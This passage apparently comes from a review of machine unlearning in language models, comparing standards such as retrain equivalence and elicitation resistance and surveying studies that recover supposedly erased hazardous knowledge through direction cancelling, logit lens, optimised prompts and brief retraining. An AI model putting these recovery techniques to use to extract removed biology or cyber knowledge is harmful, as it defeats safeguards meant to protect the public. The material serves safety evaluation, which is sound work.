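A second difficulty affects honest developers. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent. The paper proves that, for a type of linear regression, if two models learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent drives their predictions apart exponentially.

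Suppose the forget set is one example whose right answer is 1, and two models predict 0.9 and 0.8 for it because they were trained in different orders. Gradient ascent pushes each prediction away from the right answer by an amount proportional to its current error. If each step multiplies the error by 1.5, the models predict about −4.8 and −10.5 after ten steps. The gap between them has grown from 0.1 to about 5.8, so no retrained model can be close to both.

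Long runs of gradient ascent ruin a model, so the team also tested short runs on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other stages kept their order, so retraining without it should produce the same model for all four versions. The team then unlearned the refusals from each version in the same way.

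One pass of gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had been trained on refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had been trained on them last. For some models, the effect on math accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. Even versions that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning diverged during it.

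In almost every case, unlearning was slowest when the refusals came last in fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models forget facts from fine-tuning more easily than facts from pretraining, because Yu and colleagues compared only stages of fine-tuning and unlearned a behaviour instead of facts.

The order of training even affected what kind of forgetting took place. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answers and then unlearned one wording. This also made it less likely to give the other wording with two of the six training orders, but not with the other four.

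According to Yu and colleagues, when training happens in stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it reaches retrain equivalence, it works without knowing the order of training, and it uses only the forget set. Their theorem does not apply to RMU, which also uses a retain set, or to certified methods, which usually need more than the forget set. But that is not evidence that RMU reaches retrain equivalence. The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem because they show that the four versions diverged but do not measure how far each was from a retrained model.

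### Elicitation resistance needs a budget

A claim of elicitation resistance can be written as

best(access, data, compute) ≤ s

where the left side is the highest score on the hazardous task that any attack within those three limits achieves. If someone leaves out the limits, the claim means nothing. An attacker with enough text and computing power can overwrite all the weights and train a new model, so every model fails. An attacker who may ask only one polite question will fail against almost any model that refuses.

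All three limits matter in practice. Methods like RMU have withstood a prompt search but not retraining. Filtered models have withstood retraining on harmless text, but not retraining on hazardous papers, which cost an estimated $50 in computing.

The data limit also affects the choice of s, because any model can learn the answers from text that contains them. The score s should therefore be close to what the same attack achieves on a model that was never trained on the material.

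Nobody can calculate the left side of the inequality for a large model. Each attack gives only a lower bound, which a later attack may raise. Barez and colleagues warn that developers who concentrate on a few measures can overlook failures, because there are many ways to elicit knowledge. A developer can report the strongest attack that a capable team found within the limits, which is useful evidence but much weaker than the proof behind LEACE.

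### How the standards come apart

A model can meet the first standard and fail the other two. In the example with four activations, LEACE prevents linear classifiers from recovering the label, but a later layer can still reconstruct it. The model is also no closer to a retrained one, because its weights haven't changed.

A model trained without the forget set meets retrain equivalence by definition. It may still lack linear guardedness, since linear probes could pick out medical words in models that had never been trained to predict them. It is also not necessarily hard to teach, as the protein models showed, and it may even produce the unwanted content without further training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which might still draw something resembling him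 because it can generalise from other material.

Damaging a model can make knowledge hard to recover without making the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. When Maini and colleagues asked one unlearned model about an invented author's plans, its answer trailed off into "running running running". That answer reveals nothing about the author, but a model that had never been trained on the author would reply in normal sentences. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports the same problem on TOFU, where several methods produced mostly nonsense about the forgotten authors and so scored far below the retrained model. In the extreme case, if a developer replaced all the weights with random numbers, recovering the knowledge would take as much computation as training a new model, but the randomized model would not match any retrained model.

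Retrain equivalence with a small ε rules out hidden knowledge, much as Deeb and Roger's mutual-information standard does, but it makes the model only as resistant as one trained on filtered data. In the definition of retrain equivalence, S can be the set of models against which a particular attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds against 10% of retrained models, and an unlearning method has an ε of 0.1 and a δ of zero, then the attack succeeds against at most about 11% of unlearned models. The same reasoning applies to every attack, including those nobody has invented. With an ε of 5, the bound would be above 100%, so the guarantee would not limit this attack.

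### Matching the standard to the purpose

Retrain equivalence suits privacy law best, because a person who asks for deletion can point to particular records. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often read the GDPR's right to erasure as covering trained models as well as the data, but that lawyers still debate this. Barez and colleagues observe that the law treats data as either deleted or not, although unlearning comes in degrees. If the right does cover models, courts will have to decide how closely an unlearned model must match a retrained one, because the GDPR doesn't specify a tolerance ε.

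Retrain equivalence may also fail to give the person what they want. If the remaining training data includes a newspaper article with the same facts as the deleted record, a retrained model can still repeat them. Stopping that would require suppressing the output, which is a separate task.

For fairness, retrain equivalence is usually the wrong standard, because there is no forget set. An employer who wants gender to have no influence on hiring doesn't want to delete the women's records or the men's. Linear guardedness suits an employer who makes yes-or-no decisions with a linear classifier. With a nonlinear classifier, some of the bias can return, so the employer should also measure bias in the decisions.

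Preventing misuse calls for elicitation resistance. Retrain equivalence is too weak for this purpose because a model can meet it even if an attacker could cheaply teach the model the hazardous knowledge. It is also too strict, because a model fails if it is worse at dangerous virology than a retrained model would be, which would not concern a safety team. A developer of the virology model could instead claim that a skilled team with the weights, public biology papers and $10,000 of computing raised the model's score on the hazardous questions to no more than 30%. Someone else could test that claim, and a buyer or regulator could decide whether $10,000 is enough.

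## What it means when probes and questions find nothing

When a developer reports that a skilled team couldn't raise the virology model's score above 30%, the value of that negative result depends on how often the same test would find nothing in a model that still had the knowledge. Suppose removal and hiding seem equally likely at first, and the test finds nothing 95% of the time when the knowledge has been removed and 90% of the time when it is hidden. Finding nothing then raises the probability of removal from 50% to only 51%. If the test missed hidden knowledge just 10% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to about 90%.

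Nobody knows these rates for a large model, but running several tests on the same weights gives some idea of them. If one test recovers answers that another missed, the earlier miss was poor evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

### Different tests on the same weights

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after applying the unlearning method RMU. Asked directly, the model answered 29.9% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, down from 64.4% before unlearning. The team took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a refusal or gibberish couldn't hide a preference for the right one.

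They then looked for answers inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This can reveal an answer that the model computes in an earlier layer and later suppresses. The best layer's accuracy was 66.2% in the original model and 31.8% in the unlearned one, which agrees with the failure of linear probes in the WMDP paper.

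The next test left the model's weights unchanged and cancelled one direction in the activations at each layer while the model was running. The team had found these directions by comparing activations before and after unlearning. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original score, and the MMLU score hardly changed.

The answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights, not from the directions. The directions came partly from the original model, but each layer had only one, an average that was the same for every question, so it couldn't indicate whether the answer to a particular question was B or C.

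The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP biology for this model and two others the team trained from the same original. The team trained one with NPO and taught the other to refuse hazardous questions using DPO, a standard way of training on preferred and rejected answers.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
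| Optimised text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Training on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The first two rows make RMU look like the most thorough method and refusal training like the most superficial. The last row reverses that order. Someone who had seen the logit lens detect hidden knowledge in a refusal-trained model might reasonably have trusted it on an RMU model, where it detects almost nothing.

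The 62.4% in this paper came from training on five forget-set samples, not five retain-set samples as Feng and colleagues say. The result for ten retain-set samples is better evidence that the knowledge was hidden, since those samples didn't contain the answers.

Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, because less knowledge could usually be recovered from it. Its result in the last row is weak evidence for this, though, because cancelling directions also lowered that model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, and a damaged model may answer wrongly even if it retains the knowledge. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

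### Why the activations looked empty

A model's layers compute the answer from the question rather than retrieving a written answer stored in the weights. RMU disrupts the activations before most of that computation takes place.

Suppose a small model's activations have three coordinates, and the model rescales each activation to a length of 1.41 before the next layer uses it. A question about a virus produces (1, 1, 0). A neuron in the next layer adds the first two coordinates, subtracts 1.5, and outputs the result if it is positive. Here it outputs 0.5, which later layers turn into the right answer. If unlearning adds 20 to the third coordinate whenever the topic is hazardous, the activation for the virus question becomes about (0.07, 0.07, 1.41) after rescaling. The first two coordinates now add up to only 0.14, so the neuron outputs zero.

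A probe on the later layers finds no trace of the answer because the model never computed it. Yet the neuron's weights are unchanged, and setting the third coordinate back to zero restores the output of 0.5. A probe on the earlier activation might still detect which virus the question is about, but not the answer, since the question doesn't include it.

In the LEACE example with four activations, the information was present and a nonlinear probe could read it, but here even a perfect probe would find nothing unless it had learned virology from its own training data. However good the probe is, finding nothing in the activations doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, so a test has to let the model do the computation.

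### When a probe finds too much

Probes can also mislead in the other direction, by detecting information the model doesn't use. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on versions of the text in which generic words replaced distinctive ones. They measured success by "familiarity", a score GPT-4 gives to the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages. They also compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, and released the model so others could attack it.

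The unlearned model's familiarity score had fallen by 77%. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this measure favored the unlearning method, because a high score requires the words the model had learned to avoid. They wrote 1,239 trivia questions with two options each, which a model can answer with just "A" or "B". On these, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original. On short-answer versions it did slightly better.

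They also trained linear probes to use the models' activations to pick the right option. When the wrong options were easy to rule out, the probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original. On both models, the probes were clearly more accurate than the original Llama-2's own answers.

That last result is a reason to be cautious about the probes. Both models may encode answers that they don't give. But the easy wrong options were also less closely related to the books, so a probe could have learned from its training examples to prefer whichever option sounded more like Harry Potter. In either case, the probe's accuracy overstates how much the model uses the information. Rathi and Radford's filtered models are a clearer example, since probes could pick out medical words in models that had very little medical knowledge.

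The Harry Potter model could still answer the trivia, so it was using at least some of the information that remained. The probes also suggested that the knowledge was still there, but the trivia results are better evidence. To find out whether a model uses information that a probe can read, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as in the concept-scrubbing experiments.

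### Asking in another way

Most people who test an unlearned model can only ask it questions. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) varied the form of the questions, for example by translating them, replacing technical terms or putting five solved questions on another subject first. They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU (which is based on gradient ascent), and report that these changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%.

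That largest gain, from 1.0% to 17.8% for a Llama-3 model on WMDP cybersecurity, still left accuracy below random guessing. Scores could start so low because responses that didn't choose an option counted as wrong. The paper also reports accuracy on only the questions the model answered, and dividing the overall accuracy by this figure gives the fraction it answered.

Translation into Hindi was the most effective change for the released RMU version of Zephyr on WMDP biology, raising accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. The share of questions answered rose from about 37% to 91%, while accuracy on those questions fell from 39.1% to 32.1%. So the translation mostly got the model to respond and did little to recover correct answers. Across both WMDP subjects, the two RMU models got 27% to 40% of answered questions right, with or without the changes.

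Doshi and Stickland's questions missed nearly all the knowledge that RMU had left in the model. When they trained the same Zephyr model on ordinary web text, it scored 65.7%, against 66.3% for the original. Without that test, these results would have suggested that RMU had removed most of the knowledge.

A more elaborate search for prompts can do better, as the 53.9% in the table above shows, but a positive result needs checking too. Feng and colleagues found that the same kind of optimised text gave 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer, as it would for an attacker who wants a protocol. Łucki and colleagues had noticed something similar. Their prompts could get an RMU model responding again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

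Feng and colleagues also suspect that the added text may supply knowledge instead of uncovering it. They estimate that its 100 tokens can carry at most about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the right answers to 55% of the biology questions. Łucki and colleagues' search used only six questions, so it could not have learned the answers to the other 1,267. A second experiment is more troubling. Feng and colleagues optimised text on a model trained on the test answers, then added it to the prompts of an ordinary small Llama model that had not undergone unlearning. That model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The text may have drawn out knowledge the model did not usually show, or it may have supplied clues. Researchers should at least try the same added text on the original model before they credit a gain to hidden knowledge.

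### Deciding what counts as a leak

Written answers have to be judged for leaks, and the choice of judge can affect the result as much as the attack does. When Gupta and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned two TOFU authors, their judge scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against models unlearned with NPO and 84.3% against those unlearned with RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

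A threshold of 0.2 is lenient, but raising it wouldn't solve the problem. In the team's hand check of ten responses, one model wrote that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the reference answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge scored this false answer 0.739 and a response that revealed a true fact 0.190, so no threshold could sort both correctly.

The team also found that the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with a measure of shared wording. That is weak support, because such a measure would make the same mistake. The false answer differed from the reference sentence only in the two occupations.

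Three of the ten responses came from the RMU model. Two described an invented novelist as an expert on the programming language C#, and the judge counted one of these as a leak. The third was a partial leak. Three responses are weak evidence, but RMU's 84.3%, the highest figure in the comparison, may include many answers the model confidently made up.

The missing control is a model that never saw the two authors. If the attack succeeds at rate U on the unlearned model, O on the original and N on the never-trained one, a fair measure of recovery is

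(U − N) / (O − N)

If N were 20%, NPO's 72.8% would mean that the attacks recovered 78% of the lost knowledge. If N were 70%, which is conceivable with a lenient judge, they would have recovered only 16%. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a TOFU model trained without the forgotten authors still answered a considerable share of plain questions correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to infer, so N is well above zero.

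Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, got a very different result for RMU on TOFU. Plain questions produced leaks in 0.25% of cases, and an automated search for adversarial prompts produced them in 16.5%. They used a smaller model, twenty forgotten authors and a different judge, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But it would be a mistake to quote either figure as RMU's leak rate. The model that wrote the prompts in *REBEL* could also see the right answers, so it may have put hints in the prompts.

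Scoring can also overstate forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that, after gradient ascent, answered a question about an author's language with a jumble of repeated words. The jumble still contained the correct answer, "English", but the overlap with the reference answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like successful forgetting.

A single response is also a small sample, because language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing in any one response has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred. *Leak@k* (2025) therefore bases its measure on repeated responses. Repeated sampling needs a control too, because pure guessing on a four-option question has a 94% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in ten tries.

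### Resistance and damage

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports the best recent result for RMU. Its benchmark, WMDP++, extends WMDP with prompt-only attacks and 100 "boundary" questions in each field, which are safe but close to the hazardous material. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. ELM trains a model to respond to hazardous topics as a novice would, SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and OrthoGrad tries to keep the unlearning updates from interfering with what the model should retain.

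| Method | Hazardous, direct | Hazardous, strongest attack | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |

The attacks clearly work on some models, so a weak test alone doesn't explain RMU's 28.1%. Diamant and colleagues call this result robust erasure. But they also tested the released RMU version of Zephyr, which was also the most resistant of its group, at 36.4%. Łucki and colleagues recovered 64.7% from that same model by cancelling directions. A model can therefore do best on this benchmark and still retain almost all of its knowledge.

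Even among prompt attacks, the results for that Zephyr model range from 36.4% here to 53.9% in Łucki and colleagues' study, although both teams used versions of the same search. The weights were identical, so the difference must come from how they ran the search and scored the answers. The higher figure is more informative, because one successful search shows that a lower result missed something.

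The Llama results also differ because Diamant and colleagues trained the Llama RMU model themselves. It lost 20 points on MMLU, whereas the released Zephyr model lost about one. Their settings include an α of 5. If this is the retain weight, it is far below the 1,200 that Li and colleagues used for the released Zephyr, and would explain much of the damage.

The fall from 100% to 26% on safe questions means the model was guessing about biology in general. GPT-5.2 wrote these questions, and no human expert checked the biology ones. They may also be easier than intended, since an 8-billion-parameter model got every one right while scoring 69.1% on WMDP. If anything, failing easy questions makes the loss look worse. The released Zephyr fell from 98% to 47%, a loss that did not show in its MMLU score. Lynch and colleagues had found the same kind of damage in the Harry Potter model, which lost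 some knowledge of English mythology and of the making of the films.

The RMU model's resistance to adversarial prompts and the damage to its general biology knowledge probably have the same cause. An adversarial prompt works by keeping the model from recognising a question as hazardous, which prevents the disruption from starting. If training has taught the model to disrupt its activations for nearly all biology, rewording a virology question is unlikely to avoid the disruption, and a student's question about how vaccines work will trigger it too.

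Damage to a model's other knowledge doesn't guarantee that the hazardous knowledge is gone. SimNPO lowered Llama's score on the safe questions about as much as RMU did, and lowered its MMLU score more, yet the attack restored its hazardous score to 60.1%. The neighbouring safe knowledge may not be gone either. When Diamant and colleagues put solved examples from the safe set before the questions, the ELM version of Zephyr went from 28% to 93% on the safe questions. Solved questions from ordinary biology courses raised its hazardous score from 26.6% to 55.8%. ELM seems to have suppressed both kinds of knowledge together.

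Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, ranked the methods in the opposite order. They tested twelve on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and found RMU and its relatives generally more vulnerable to adversarial prompts than NPO and its relatives. They suggest that the NPO group resisted better because those models had become worse at producing coherent text, leaving less for a prompt to extract. This decline didn't show up in multiple-choice tests of general ability, where NPO scored close to RMU, but NPO did much worse at following written instructions and working through arithmetic problems.

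A developer who finds that prompts recover nothing should also ask the model safe questions from the same field that require written answers. If it fails those too, the negative result may only mean that the model can no longer discuss the subject. Cancelling directions or training briefly on unrelated text would show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Diamant and colleagues tried neither on their Llama model, so the 28.1% result is evidence only about what prompts can recover.

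## Concepts, facts and skills as different things to remove

Researchers have mostly recovered single facts from unlearned models, because the multiple-choice questions they use mainly test facts. The virology developer has a wider goal, since a model that helps someone plan a dangerous experiment needs skill at planning experiments as well as facts about viruses. The methods and tests that suit a fact may not suit a skill.

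### Two senses of "concept"

For Belrose and colleagues, a concept is an attribute of the input, such as the gender of the person a biography describes. In unlearning research, "concept" usually means a topic the model knows about. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, try to remove topics such as Harry Potter and guns. They distinguish this from older erasure work, which removed attributes to reduce bias.

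An attribute such as gender comes from the input. If a biography uses the word "she", the text supplies the gender, and the model only has to detect it. But the question "Who is Harry Potter's best friend?" doesn't contain the name Ron, so the model has to get it from its weights.

Suppose an engineer labels passages by whether they concern Harry Potter and uses LEACE to erase that label from a model's representations. Linear probes can no longer pick out the Harry Potter passages, but the model may still name Ron as Harry's friend. Conversely, Rathi and Radford's models trained on filtered data recognised medical words but had little medical knowledge.

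Linear guardedness doesn't apply to topics. It concerns whether a linear probe can predict an attribute that varies from one input to the next, and what a model knows about Harry Potter doesn't vary with the input.

### Facts and skills

A topic contains many facts and sometimes skills. Researchers often write a fact as a triple, such as (Harry Potter, best friend, Ron Weasley). A skill is the ability to handle cases the model has never seen, such as multiplying two new numbers or finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program.

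Models seem to store facts in fairly stable locations. Atil and colleagues cite evidence that later training barely changes where a model stores them. They also cite evidence that information about the subject of a statement is strongest in earlier layers, and information about its object in early to middle layers. The MLPs appear to store much of this information, although attention heads may hold some of it.

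Barez and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that capabilities are harder to locate because they arise when many pieces of knowledge interact. Experiments on skills give this mixed support. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tried to remove Python coding and elementary mathematics separately. Pruning neurons could remove mathematics and leave coding intact, but pruning just 0.01% of neurons to remove coding made the model produce nonsense.

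The paper's most effective method, Key Space Detection, identifies inputs that call for the unwanted skill and makes the model abstain from answering them. The method had almost no effect on MMLU scores, but the model still has the skill.

*Reveal and Release* (2025) had a model write its own solutions to short programming problems and used them as the forget set. The retain set was school mathematics, because earlier work had found that coding and mathematics activate overlapping neurons. After unlearning, the model solved no problems at the first attempt on a strict programming test, but it could still do the mathematics. This separation is surprisingly clean, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the skill is gone, since a model that made the same formatting mistake in every program would also score zero.

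*Position* (2026) uses the term "derived capability" for an ability that comes from the forget set but extends beyond its examples, such as a way of reasoning learned from worked solutions. A model can stop reproducing the solutions but still reason the same way.

| Target | Where the information is | What removal would mean | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of an input | In the input, then in the activations | The model can't tell which value the input has | Probes, and checks on whether behaviour still depends on the attribute |
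| Single fact | In the weights, largely in the MLPs | The weights are useless for guessing the fact | Retraining on independent facts |
| Topic | In many facts and associations | The same, for every fact that general knowledge doesn't imply | Retraining on related text that omits the answers |
| Skill | Probably across many weights | Teaching it takes as much training as teaching a model that never had it | Relearning speed, compared with such a model |

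### Why half a skill teaches the rest

Deeb and Roger's test works only if retraining a model on one set of facts, T, teaches it nothing about the other set, V. The test therefore doesn't work for skills, because retraining on T would teach the model a great deal about V.

Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove a model's ability to multiply two-digit numbers. An attacker then retrains the model on half of the 8,100 possible problems and tests it on the other half. A high score wouldn't show that the skill had been hidden rather than removed, because a model that had never seen multiplication might also learn the method from 4,050 examples. Deeb and Roger left out questions that tested skills for this reason.

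Their definition of removal has the same limit, because it relies on comparing possible worlds in which a fact differs, and 12 times 12 is 144 in every possible world. For multiplication, one can only compare the unlearned model with a model that never learned to multiply, as Lee and colleagues did when they removed arithmetic by distillation.

That comparison is hard to set up for finding software flaws because it requires a model that writes good code but has never learned to find flaws, and finding flaws is part of learning to write code. If such a model learned the skill quickly, quick relearning by an unlearned model would be weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Similarly, training the protein models on measurements from non-viral proteins also improved their predictions for viral ones.

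### ELM: writing like a novice

RMU specifies what a model's activations should look like on hazardous text, but not what the model should write. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which instead trains a model to produce text that the original model would classify as written by a novice.

The original model serves as the judge. The team puts one of two introductions before a hazardous passage, describing the writer either as an expert in bioweapons or as a novice. Words that become more probable after the expert introduction are signs of expertise. For each next token x, the new model's target probability is proportional to

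P(x) × (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

All three probabilities come from the original model and also depend on the preceding text. The exponent η sets the strength of the change.

For example, suppose the original model gives "polymerase" a probability of 10%, which becomes 2% after the novice introduction and 20% after the expert one. For "germ", the three figures are 5%, 8% and 4%. With η = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of "polymerase" by 0.1 and that of "germ" by 2. This makes "germ" ten times as likely as "polymerase", when it was originally half as likely.

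Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. Taken literally, this means that if one word's novice-to-expert ratio is 1% higher than another's, the formula raises its probability relative to the other's by an extra factor of about 145. The target then depends mostly on which word sounds most like a novice, and hardly on the original probabilities. This may be why the text sometimes makes little sense. The team suspects the change to the probabilities is too aggressive in some cases.

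ELM uses a retain loss to keep the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's. Smaller models also need a fluency loss, which trains them to write text sampled from the target distribution. This text is generated after a sentence that calls the topic harmful and suggests something more fun. ELM makes all its changes through small adapters in the early layers. Fine-tuning Zephyr-7B's weights without this restriction lowered its MMLU score to 45.2%.

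The table gives the scores before and after ELM, in per cent.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

These scores are about as good as RMU's on Zephyr, and ELM also worked on much larger models. Models edited with ELM wrote more fluently about hazardous topics than those edited with RMU, judging by how well another language model could predict their text. On four-option questions about Harry Potter, ELM lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU lowered it to 51.0%, and the model that Eldan and Russinovich had released scored 58.6%.

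The team wanted ELM models to behave as if they had never encountered the topic, but one example suggests they don't always. Asked about virus genomes and vaccine development, Zephyr rambled and then wrote that the subject "sounds too dangerous to pursue". A model with no knowledge of viruses would have no basis for calling the question dangerous. ELM seems to train models to avoid the topic as well as to be ignorant of it. This fits Diamant and colleagues' finding that a few solved biology questions restored much of what an ELM model had apparently lost.

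Studies conflict on how much erased knowledge a model regains through retraining. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained their Zephyr model on the forget set, biology accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 42.2% and cybersecurity accuracy from 27.2% to 29.4%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues retrained ELM models on text that left out the answers, and accuracy returned to 85% of its original level on one model and 103% on another. The second study used different topics, different models and open-ended questions, so both results could be right. But its attack recovered more accuracy from less helpful training text, so the first attack was probably weak.

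### PISCES: editing the weights behind a topic

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own method, PISCES, changes selected weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model. It relies on the way an MLP produces its output:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Each vector v is a row of weights, and each number a measures how strongly the corresponding neuron responds to the input. A vector makes some words more likely, but it usually mixes several topics, so deleting it would do too much damage.

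PISCES separates the topics with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. An autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can also break down the vectors v, since the outputs are sums of those vectors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the features that represent the topic, by checking which words each feature makes more or less likely. For the culture of Greece, the team kept a feature linked to "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece". They rejected one that also covered "Italians" and "Egyptians".
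2. Find the vectors in which those features are strong.
3. Set those features to negative values in each of these vectors, rebuild the vectors, and put them back into the model.

The third step makes the target feature's strength negative instead of just setting it to zero. Suppose a vector has a strength of 3 on a Harry Potter feature and 2 on a boarding-school feature, and 3 is the highest strength the Harry Potter feature reaches anywhere in the layer. With a multiplier of 10, PISCES changes the 3 to −30 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The team tried multipliers from 4 to 50.

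After PISCES edits the model, weights that used to promote Harry Potter push strongly against it. This could also suppress facts stored in the attention heads, which PISCES doesn't edit. Someone with the same autoencoder could look for the unusually negative features and reverse their signs, although this wouldn't restore the original strengths.

The team tested PISCES on eleven topics, with 50 open-ended questions for each. They also asked about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. For the relearning test, they retrained each model on text about the topic after removing sentences that might answer the questions. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's. MEMIT, an older method, can edit many facts at once, each written as a triple.

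| Model | Method | Erased topic | Similar topics | MMLU | Erased topic after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
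| | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

PISCES is clearly more selective than ELM. On Llama, it is no better than RMU before retraining but much better afterward. This is good evidence that editing the weights that encode a topic makes the loss more lasting, although retraining still restored half to two-thirds of the original accuracy. MEMIT's low recovery on Gemma is less impressive because that model had also lost much of its general knowledge.

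PISCES can erase only concepts the autoencoder has features for. It worked best on topics with clear features, such as golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, and less well on uranium, whose features were poor. Dangerous virology may be harder still, because it shares nearly all its vocabulary with ordinary virology, so an autoencoder may have no separate feature for it.

### Different objectives for different functions

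Atil and colleagues argued in May 2026 that unlearning needs different training objectives for different functions of language, just as developers use different objectives to teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse requests. They compared unlearning dangerous knowledge with unlearning toxic language. An RMU-style loss barely reduced toxicity, so they designed a different loss for it.

The new method trains a linear probe for toxicity at each of nine layers, spread from early to late. It then fine-tunes the model to minimise

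forget loss = sum over layers of (h · w)²

Here h is the activation at the last token of a toxic text, and w is that layer's probe direction. The loss is zero when the activations have no component along any of the nine directions. Changing only one or two layers had little effect, probably because the directions differ much between layers.

This objective reduced toxicity by 6–24%. The team's combined score for unlearning and general knowledge rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama 3.1, and by 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. RMU lowered the score on three models and left it unchanged on the fourth.

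The results match the two senses of "concept". The objective that worked on toxicity, which is an attribute of a text, resembles linear erasure built into the weights. For dangerous knowledge, which is a topic, the team used a variant of RMU that improved on the original for three of the four models.

The study is weaker evidence for a general rule. It reports results for using the knowledge objective on toxicity, but not for using the toxicity objective on knowledge. The two objectives also differ in how many layers they change and which tokens they use, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The tests covered only two functions, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

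### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a developer removes a fact completely, someone may be able to work it out from what the model still knows. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented family. A model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

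Let K be the set of facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of rules for deduction. The model has "deeply" unlearned a target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω is the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts under the rules. Ideally, U is a minimal set, one from which the developer couldn't leave out any fact without making k deducible again.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules linking the relationships. They then tried to unlearn one relationship at a time, which could require removing more than ten facts.

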